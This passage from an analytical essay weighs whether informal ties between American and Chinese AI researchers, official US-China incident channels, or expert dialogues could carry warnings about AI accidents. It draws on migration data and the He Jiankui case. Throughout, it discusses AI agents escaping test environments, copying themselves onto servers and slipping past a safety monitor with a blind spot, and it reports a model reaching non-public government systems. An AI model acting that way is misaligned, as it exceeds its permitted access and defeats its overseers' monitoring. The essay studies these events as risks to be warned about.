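Some senators think the risk is too high anyway, at least in government laboratories. In January 2026, Tom Cotton and ten other Republicans urged the Energy Department to expel Chinese nationals from its sites (The Washington Times, 2026). The lawmakers argued that the department cannot vet so many people, particularly when China hides their links to the Communist Party (New Kerala, 2026). Toner also wants more vetting at AI companies, but with "a scalpel" instead of "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

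The security side can answer more simply that a lab can hire Chinese-born researchers and still forbid them to discuss their work with anyone in China. The lab would keep almost all the benefits that Sheehan and Toner describe, so their argument strongly supports hiring but only weakly supports informal warnings.

Suspicion based on origin also falls mostly on innocent people. Suppose that 5 people in a hypothetical group of 1,000 Chinese-born researchers are passing on secrets, and that a screening method flags 80% of the guilty and only 5% of the innocent. It would flag 4 guilty people and about 50 innocent ones. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told the Select Committee that policy should depend on evidence of what someone has done, and never on ancestry.

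At the same hearing, Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked members not to let their response to real threats turn into harassment of Chinese-Americans. Moolenaar agreed, and described Chinese-Americans as targets of Beijing who need protection. Other supporters of tighter security reply that China's intelligence service selects people by ethnicity, so an employer that ignores origin is overlooking how the service recruits. Banks and Grassley cited that claim, and asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs and which jobs are closed to them.

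Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a fairer method, in which labs judge people by their contacts and conduct, as defence companies already can under American export rules. Those companies may check whether an employee travels regularly to certain countries, has business there or stays in touch with their nationals. Under the proposal, most staff would need only basic checks, but anyone who tests models for dangerous cyber abilities would get a closer review of their foreign contacts. This would spare the many Chinese-American researchers who know nobody in China, but it would also pick out the tester who knows about the accident and has been writing to a man at a Chinese lab every few weeks for years.

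## The case for leaving warnings to governments and organised dialogues

If the tester's employer forbids her to write to her friend, it can still tell the US government about the escape, and American officials can tell Chinese ones. Supporters of the third view think warnings should go that way even when two researchers trust each other completely, because a researcher writing to a friend cannot speak for her lab and keeps no proper record. She also can't prove what she says without handing over secrets, and nobody will protect her if her employer finds out.

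Authority matters most when an AI system does harm across a border. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials would want to know at once whether the United States had attacked them. The tester could tell a friend in China that it was an accident, but she knows nothing about what American intelligence agencies are doing, and no Chinese commander would stand down on her word. A Tsinghua University scholar warns in *China US launch AI dialogue* that people could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and the university's Center for International Security and Strategy has the same worry about cyber incidents involving AI. A denial from the US government would not settle the matter, but it would carry more weight than the tester's, because a government that lies about one accident will have trouble convincing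 anyone about the next.

Mistakes in a warning are easier to correct when there is a record of who received it. A tester who reports that a monitor missed an escape might learn a week later that it did so only because a colleague had switched it off. By then her message might have passed through four other people who would never see her correction. Officials who send a dated notice know who received it and can withdraw it. They can also ask the lab for its logs before passing the warning on, and answer questions from the other side without naming the employee who spoke up.

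### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

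The United States then proposed an alert system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, after a weekend of talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

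Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own version. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
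| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

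"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human, but an "SI incident" does not have to involve such a system. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, yet the Chinese government still writes "AI".

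The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use them to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse is a different problem from an accident in a lab. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). That position leaves little room for an international body that could check either side's warnings.

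### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

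Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

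The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. If Bessent's version is right, the leaders went well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an agreement that only one side describes is a weak basis for action in a crisis.

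None of these accounts reports any progress on the incident channel, and whether the exchange due in November took place is unclear. The Korea Times said it might have been the Shenzhen meeting itself, and two days before that meeting the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, which could eventually include rules for the channel. They expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

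### Who would answer, and about what

Neither government has said publicly which incidents they must report, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A real case shows how hard it is to set a threshold. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident did no known harm to China or the United States, so a rule limited to national security would probably exclude it, yet a Chinese lab running similar exercises would benefit from hearing about it. The same rule would probably exclude the case of the tester's agent, which her lab stopped within an hour.

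If a lower threshold led every lab to report every escape from a test, officials might soon stop reading the reports. Governments could solve this by keeping two lists, one for emergencies and one for lessons that engineers could read later, but they have not announced any plan to do so.

Staffing has caused trouble before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at Geneva in 2024, where the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks. The 2026 talks have a different problem because they grew out of trade negotiations. Officials who work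 on tariffs may not see why a monitor that reads only an agent's plan is dangerous, so they would need to know which engineer to call.

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared idea of how to respond to an alert. If American officials reported that an agent had escaped and might have copied itself onto foreign servers, Chinese officials might disconnect important networks, ask for the agent's code or suspect that the alert was a cover story for an attack. The Americans might refuse to send the code because it would reveal how the model works. It would be better to settle such questions before an accident, and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told reporters that even a channel for sharing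 observations about incidents would be an important start, according to ThePrint.

A warning sent through the official channel would carry authority and presumably leave a record, but for now there is no agreed way to check it. Whether the employee who first speaks up is protected depends on her lab and her government, and the agreement doesn't cover how they treat her.

### What officials know

A government can pass on only what it knows, and it usually learns about an AI accident from the developer. For the tester's news to reach a Chinese lab through official channels, her managers would have to report it to an American agency, which would have to decide that it mattered and send it to Beijing. A Chinese ministry would then have to choose which companies to tell, and all these steps would bring back the delays that a private message avoids.

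If the incident channel had existed at the time of the attack on Hugging Face, using it before OpenAI admitted its part might have made matters worse. American officials could have told Beijing only that an unknown attacker had used an unusual degree of automation, which would have sounded like an accusation.

A government official who hears a rumour can ask every lab in the country about it, and a lab will find it harder to ignore a government than a former classmate. Governments can also require reports, as China already does in some of its AI rules. Reporting rules would therefore improve the official channel more than better phone links between the two governments would.

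### When the other side won't pick up

Official channels can fail when the two countries most need them. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked the same day for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined, and later said that the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Regular military talks resumed only after the two countries' presidents met that November.

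One reply is that officials are more likely to use a line if they talk regularly. For AI, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". An official who speaks to the same counterpart every month about dull matters makes no concession by answering once more. Each also learns how the other normally sounds, and so can recognise an unusual message. RAND's history of the nuclear locks also supports this view.

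The balloon case is a poor test of that reply because the habit of talking had already lapsed when the balloon appeared, even though Austin had met the Chinese defence minister in Cambodia less than three months earlier. China had suspended several routine military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The case does show that China will cut off routine contact as well when it wants to protest, so a habit of talking offers limited protection.

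An AI warning may be easier to receive than Austin's call, which was meant to discuss a confrontation for which each side blamed the other. A government that warns about its own escaped model is admitting a fault, and the other side gains by listening. It could also send the warning in writing, which nobody has to answer in public. A warning about the other side's model would be much less welcome.

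The link to trade talks could help, because both governments want those talks to continue and the officials involved meet often. But the trade truce that the leaders extended in September runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, a dispute over soybeans or chips may stop the people responsible for AI alerts from speaking to each other. A separate line between the militaries would provide a partial backup. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, though it would suit a suspected attack better than a faulty safety monitor.

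### Experts around a table

Track 2 dialogues continued while the governments were not discussing AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began theirs in October 2019 and have since held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to China Focus. Private foundations fund the dialogue. The participants have written a glossary that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. This matters for warnings because two governments that disagree about what "incident" means could each keep every promise and still fail to warn the other.

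The International Dialogues on AI Safety focus on technical dangers. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including systems copying themselves without human control and the use of AI to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed systems that deceive people.

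Several participants have had careers in both countries. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, taught at Stanford and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang Yaqin worked for Microsoft in both countries and was later president of the Chinese technology company Baidu before joining Tsinghua. Both can talk to American colleagues they have known for years and to Chinese officials who respect them as insiders. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner who has also taken part, has no such background, but his presence adds to the meetings' scientific credibility.

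There is no public evidence that anyone has passed on news of a particular accident at these meetings. Their published results are definitions and statements of principle, though a participant could have mentioned an accident privately. The meetings are also too infrequent for urgent news, with five in about three years, and Chinese participants may need official approval to travel. They are better suited to preparing people for a warning. Someone who helped write the red line on self-copying will understand at once why an agent that copies itself is alarming, and will know whom to call in the other country.

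It is less clear whether these experts could get their own governments to act. China Focus reports that participants in the International Dialogues advise their governments, but also that Track 2 experts and the specialists who brief Congress work largely separately. Chinese participants often belong to institutions close to the state. That could help a warning reach an official quickly, but it would also make an American wonder whether a Chinese colleague was free to keep anything private.

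### Replacing the official line or prompting its use

Personal ties can't replace official channels for an accident that looks like an attack. Only a government can say that it did not order an attack, offer to share evidence and promise to stop the system responsible. A private message might do harm if it arrived first and contradicted the official account on a small point. The case for leaving warnings to governments is weaker for a problem inside a lab, such as the blind spot in the monitor. A Chinese lab can test its own monitor without anyone's permission, and an official channel built for emergencies may never be used to warn it of such a problem.

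Friends could still prompt governments to talk. The man in Beijing could tell his manager that American labs may have had trouble with their log servers, and the manager could ask a ministry to raise the question through the incident channel. American officials would then have a specific question to ask the labs. The answer would be more credible than the original message, and he would no longer have to persuade anyone that his friend was telling the truth.

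That route carries a serious risk for the tester. If only six people knew about the escape, her employer would know from a precise question from Beijing that one of them had talked. Her friend could make the question broader, but a lab can answer a broad question truthfully without revealing much. A Track 2 meeting makes it easier to hide the source, because an expert can propose log servers as a topic without explaining why.

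An official alert can also prompt an informal conversation. The alert will probably be short and cautious, because several agencies will have edited it. A Chinese engineer who receives a notice that "an agentic system exceeded its authorised environment" will want to know what to check, and may know an American who could explain it in two sentences. The governments will already have disclosed the accident, so the American would reveal less by answering than by sending the first warning. She would still need to know which details her employer allowed her to discuss.

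## Whether the ties reach people who would know of a danger

Whether a Chinese engineer has an American friend he can ask to explain an alert depends largely on how many researchers have moved between the two countries. Several organisations have tried to count them by tracing the careers of people who publish leading AI research.

### Who left China and who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with 675 researchers whose papers the NeurIPS conference had accepted in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American universities or companies that year. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three worked in other countries. That is close to the historical rate, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a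 doctorate stayed, so years of political tension had not caused an exodus from this group.

But the study followed people who had already moved, so it could not show how many younger researchers were coming. A later Carnegie Endowment study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, does show this. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and compared them with a smaller sample from 2022. The table adds 2019 figures from Sheehan and Zhuang.

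| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The last row seems to count against the hope that friends will pass on warnings. In 2019 most of these Chinese graduates worked abroad, but by 2025 more than two-thirds worked in China. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules.

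The last two rows are less discouraging when multiplied together. They show that Chinese graduates working outside China made up about 18% of all authors in 2019, 20% in 2022 and 18% in 2025, so their share barely changed. Meanwhile, the group working in China grew from about 11% of all authors to 39%. In 2019 there were 17 Chinese graduates abroad for every ten at home, and by 2025 there were fewer than five. A typical researcher in Beijing is now much less likely to have an old classmate in California, though a researcher in California may have as many in Beijing as ever.

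Very few researchers who started in the United States now work in China. For each one who does, 30 who started in China now work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Nearly all researchers with ties created by migration therefore began their careers in China, and they are the people American security staff are most likely to watch.

### What the counts leave out

Both studies infer a researcher's country of origin from where they took their first degree, which Sheehan and Zhuang call a rough proxy. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known AI scientists in America, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so this method would count her as American. It would also miss the ties to China of an American professor who has supervised ten Chinese students.

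The 69% figure for people working in China includes returnees, so the share without American ties must be lower. Someone who spent six years at an American university and then went home counts towards the figure, along with someone who has never left China.

The figures also vary with the method, though the trend runs in the same direction in every version. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American and Chinese shares of the 2022 authors at 42% and 28%, compared with 46% and 27% in the later study. The Economist's own analysis found that 51% of the 2025 authors had started in China, not 57%, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

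According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the data came from career histories that researchers had entered on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results. Researchers who keep a full history there may differ from those who don't.

A more serious problem is that a conference count includes only people who publish. Google employed more of the sampled authors than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST had all overtaken it. Google may have lost researchers or published less. If American companies now keep more of their work secret, the American share would fall even if nobody moved to China. The count would also miss many of the people most likely to see an accident, because they work on models their employers don't write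 papers about.

### The people behind DeepSeek's models

A study of one company avoids some of these problems. For the Hoover Institution (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. They found where 271 of them had worked or studied. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and another 80 had at some point been at an American one.

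This measures missing ties better than the conference figures do, because it separates returnees from people who never left. It is still indirect, since a DeepSeek engineer who has always lived in Hangzhou may have an old classmate at Google, and an author who once spent time at Stanford may have lost touch with everyone there.

A year earlier, Johnston and Zegart found a slightly higher share of purely Chinese careers, 55.2%, among the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers, so the study doesn't show ties disappearing at the lab. The evidence for a decline in ties comes from the conference counts. DeepSeek is an example of a leading Chinese lab after many researchers have chosen to stay in China.

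Many of the American connections are also brief. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the 2025 version of the study, Johnston and Zegart found that 63% of the DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. A year is long enough to make many acquaintances, who by Granovetter's theory are good at carrying news, but it is a short time to make a friend who would risk a job to send it. The study used publication records that the Hoover Institution took from the OpenAlex catalogue, which can miss a summer internship or make a short visit look longer than it was.

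International experience is more common near the top of the company. A core team of 31 people appears on all seven papers, and only ten of them have purely Chinese careers, compared with more than half of the wider group. The Hoover Institution found that the 80 authors with experience in the United States were the most accomplished in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China. A warning to one of these people would probably reach someone whom colleagues respect.

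More researchers may return to China in future. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers he or she knew had gone back, three times the rate among the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed. That figure is one student's impression, but Ant Group, Kuaishou and other Chinese companies have set up booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees. Each person who goes back brings ties with American friends to a Chinese company, so a rise in returns would partly make up for the ties lost because other researchers never leave.

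### Papers written together

Joint papers are more direct evidence of a working relationship than a degree is. American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to Georgetown University figures in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Britain and Australia were a distant second and third among China's partners.

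Metz and Tan report that alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, found Microsoft had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 prominent papers since 2018, more than any other company. Meta had at least 28. Apple, Google, Intel and Salesforce had also written widely read papers with Chinese partners. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the companies named, though the list may be incomplete. If they have few such papers, the joint papers provide little evidence about ties to two of the labs whose accidents would matter most.

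Microsoft's total reflects its long-established research labs in China. Kaiming He, for example, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate in Hong Kong before joining Microsoft's Beijing lab, where he and colleagues developed ResNet, a design that influenced most later AI models. According to 凤凰网, he is now a tenured professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind. People who worked with him in Beijing could have a tie to a leading American lab without having lived in America, and a study of their affiliations might show only Chinese addresses.

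Whether joint work is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. The total over a decade is large, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million publications and concluded that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation", in which the research networks around the two countries have been separating. The joint share of NeurIPS papers also fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, although two years are too few to establish a trend.

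A joint paper doesn't prove that its authors talk to each other. A paper with 20 authors may have come from one friendship between two professors, and the other authors may never have exchanged a message. Some of the closest ties, such as those between former flatmates who now work on secret models, produce no papers.

Sharing tools is even weaker evidence, because researchers can download a model without knowing anyone at the company that made it. WIRED found that 106 of the NeurIPS papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Meta's Llama models, and that 63 papers with American authors involved Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The overlap does show that a warning from one country would often be relevant in the other. If a tester in Shanghai finds that a safeguard fails in Qwen, American laboratories that build on Qwen have the same problem.

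### Senior people with a past in the other country

A few returnees run the companies that would have to act on a warning. One is Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and completed a doctorate in four years at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of papers with some of the most influential people in the field. The Straits Times reports that Apple wanted to hire him and that Stanford and MIT were open to taking him on as a researcher. Sheehan and Zhuang write that Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars and that many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models.

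As founder and chief executive, Yang could presumably delay a Kimi release himself. He is therefore one of the best people to warn, since he would not have to convince a suspicious manager. His American friends probably include people who now hold senior jobs. But these friendships are several years old, and a former co-author who now teaches at a university will hear of an accident inside a lab only if someone at the lab talks about it.

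By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. A warning from an American would probably have to reach him through one of the authors with past ties to the United States. That adds an intermediary, though one he already employs and may trust.

Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went back, two founded companies, two took leading jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. The four who went into companies are few out of 100, but a warning has to reach only one person with enough authority.

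When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 new researchers, seven of whom came from China, Metz and Tan report. The Economist found that 15% of the people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网.

Most researchers with ties to both countries work on making models more capable, but some have run safety work. Lilian Weng, who studied at Peking University, led safety research at OpenAI as a vice-president until November 2024. Someone in that job would learn of nearly every serious test result, though she would also have had more to lose than almost anyone by sharing one privately. Unlike a junior tester, she had the authority to propose an official warning.

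### Who hears about a failed test

Many people with ties to China aren't involved closely enough in a lab's tests to hear about an accident. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors and six are finishing doctorates or in junior research posts. Only 41 work for companies, and some of those companies don't train advanced models. Professors can have excellent contacts in China and still know no more about a lab's internal tests than anyone who reads the news. Exceptions include Kaiming He, who has posts at both a university and a company.

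Within a lab, need-to-know rules limit information to staff who need it for their work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Meta's closed building for its main AI team has a similar purpose. Labs introduced such rules mainly to protect training methods, but a rule against discussing a new model also keeps people from discussing problems found in testing it.

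The more people at a lab who know of an accident, the more likely it is that one of them has a useful tie. Suppose that 15% of a lab's staff have a Chinese degree, the same share as among GPT-5 contributors, and that a third of those (a guess) have a friend at a Chinese lab who would answer a message. If the people who learn of the accident are a random selection of staff, the chances that they include at least one person with such a friend are as follows.

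| People who know of the accident | At least one has a Chinese degree | At least one has a friend at a Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 14% |
| 6 | 62% | 26% |
| 20 | 96% | 64% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% |

If 100 people know of a danger, at least one of them will almost certainly have a friend to tell. If only six know, as in the tester's case, the chance is about one in four, without accounting for whether the friend would dare to write.

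However, the people who know of a danger will not be a random selection. If a lab follows the advice to look more closely at the foreign contacts of anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities, it may move staff with Chinese friends to other work. The figures in the last column would then be too high.

News of an accident may spread further within a company than news of a discovery. When an agent escapes through a log server, the people who run the servers have to know, as do the security staff who check what else it touched, and later lawyers and managers. Engineers at AI companies also use their company's unreleased agents to write code, so an engineer without access to official test results may see an agent ignore an instruction or get around a restriction. But that engineer might not know that the safety team had recorded 30 other such events.

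Safety teams and capability teams, which make models more powerful, don't always share what they know or agree on what is serious. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. A capability researcher with many friends in Beijing may never read the safety team's reports. Members of the safety team will know far more about the danger, but they may have fewer contacts in China because they came from a field with fewer Chinese graduates.

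The migration studies don't show how many members of safety teams have such ties. The Carnegie Endowment says the conference authors it studied work on more capable models, more efficient computing and ways to adapt and compress models, among other subjects. It reports where they work but doesn't separate the people who look for dangerous behaviour from the rest. A count of safety staff by career history would be more useful for studying warnings than another count of conference authors.

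### Who could act on it in China

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI is growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and that the groups writing them are mostly at universities. A safety professor in Beijing would understand at once why a monitor that reads only an agent's plan is a problem. The professor could test public models for the problem and publish the result, but could not order a company to delay a release or take its test machines off the network.

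Chinese universities and AI companies are connected, as Z.ai's origins at Tsinghua show. Returnees such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin have taught or worked with people who now run companies. A professor could call a former student who is now a chief executive, and who would be more likely to listen to an old teacher than to a stranger in the United States.

At least one returnee heads an institute that trains models and studies their risks. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, in 2024. The laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks in 2025. As director, he could have the laboratory's own models checked after a warning, but he could not make DeepSeek check its models.

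Even people who work at the company concerned may lack the power to stop a release. Under the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal group reviews tests for dangerous abilities and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. A Chinese company's safety engineers would presumably have to persuade their leaders too. Yao Shunyu's title at Tencent, chief AI scientist, suggests he has real influence over how the company builds its models, but it doesn't show whether he could stop a release.

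The recipient may not need that much power. An engineer with access to a monitor can check it for a blind spot in an afternoon, and many labs will let an engineer do that without asking why. Postponing a release requires someone near the top. A sender who requests a small check can therefore take the warning to far more people than one who asks a company to stop, and is more likely to reach someone who can act on it.

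## Whether people passed on warnings in earlier cases

A friend at the right lab can help only if someone writes to them. Past behavior is the best guide to whether people would.

People seem to pass technical knowledge to the countries they or their families came from. Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, studied this using American patents. Patents don't list inventors' origins, so Kerr estimated them using a database of ethnic names. An inventor called Zhang, for example, is probably Chinese. The patents' citations of earlier patents showed knowledge spreading abroad through ethnic networks.

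Kerr also found that when a country's scientific links to the United States became 10% stronger, its manufacturing output rose by about 1% to 3%. The cause could run the other way, since a booming electronics industry at home might lead more people to train as engineers and emigrate. To deal with this, Kerr used changes in American immigration quotas, which altered the number of immigrants for reasons that had little to do with manufacturing abroad.

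Names are a poor measure of friendship, though, and an engineer can cite a stranger's patent. The study also supports worries about theft at least as much as hopes for warnings, because the knowledge that spread was the kind that makes factories more productive. Someone who passes on a useful design may get a job or a business partner in return, while passing on a warning usually brings only risk. What people did when they knew of a danger is therefore better evidence, and two cases from biology have left unusually detailed records.

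### He Jiankui's circle of trust

In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had created the first gene-edited babies. He earned a doctorate under Michael Deem at Rice University in Texas and worked in Stephen Quake's laboratory at Stanford before returning to China in 2012. His team used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, to alter a gene in human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. Many scientists thought this was reckless because CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, the children could pass any changes on to their own children, and doctors already had a safe way to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child.

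Cohen (2019) reports in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* that about 60 people outside the study knew or suspected that He Jiankui was running a gene-editing experiment before the public did. The count comes from Ryan Ferrell, He's publicist, who named the group the "circle of trust". The table combines Cohen's account with interviews in the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) and emails that Quake showed to reporters for The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies*.

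| Who | What they learned before the news broke | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford | The plan in August 2016, the pregnancy in April 2018 and the birth in October 2018 | Called the plan a terrible idea, then advised him to get ethical approval and proper consent |
| Michael Deem, Rice | Was in the room when couples discussed joining the trial in June 2017 | Defended the work afterwards, though his lawyers deny that he took part |
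| William Hurlbut, Stanford | Discussed embryo editing with him for many hours from 2017, and suspected by late October 2018 that he had implanted an embryo | Tried to talk him out of it |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Heard in early 2018 that an ethics board had approved the plan | Told him angrily that it was wrong, and to consult senior Chinese colleagues |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked not to hear any more |
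| Pei Duanqing, Guangzhou | The implanted embryos, a few months before November 2018, according to two unnamed sources | Strongly criticised the experiment |

Quake therefore knew of the plan more than two years before the public did, and about 20 months before the pregnancy. When He Jiankui emailed him about the pregnancy, Quake forwarded the message to a senior expert on gene editing, who replied that he had assumed someone had already done it. After the birth, Quake texted the news to another prominent scientist and asked him to keep quiet for a few more weeks. That scientist wasn't very surprised either, and suggested that He Jiankui present the work at a conference in Hong Kong.

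News of the experiment reached the United States and spread among American scientists, but nobody is known to have passed it back to anyone in China who could have stopped the work. The experiment became public because a reporter at MIT Technology Review found descriptions of it in an official Chinese register of clinical trials. By then the twins were a month old and another woman was pregnant. A Shenzhen court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019).

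### Why nobody raised the alarm

Some of the Americans wrongly thought they had already prevented the experiment. The trial had begun months before Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining what was wrong with it, but he heard nothing more and assumed that it would not go ahead. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," he told the Associated Press.

In June 2017 He Jiankui sent Quake what appeared to be a hospital ethics committee's approval of the work, and Quake believed that supervising it was now the committee's job. Quake told The New York Times that he would have been "very aggressive about telling people" if he had seen any hint of misconduct. But the hospital later said that its committee had never met to discuss the trial and that the signatures had probably been forged. *Chinese scientist told U.S. Nobelist about gene-edited babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports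 that Chinese investigators also concluded that the ethics review was fake. A friend in Shenzhen might have exposed the problem with a single phone call to the hospital.

It was also unclear whom to tell. Quake said the expert he consulted had not urged him to notify "the mythical science police". Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that nobody had an obvious way to raise concerns. The rules were vague too. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies had said that such trials might be permissible under strict conditions. A scientist who complained to the Chinese government would have been accusing a former student, based on a private conversation, of something that might have been legal. In 2021 a panel advising the World Health Organization recommended creating a way for individuals to report illegal or unsafe gene editing, according to GEN, a biotechnology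 news outlet.

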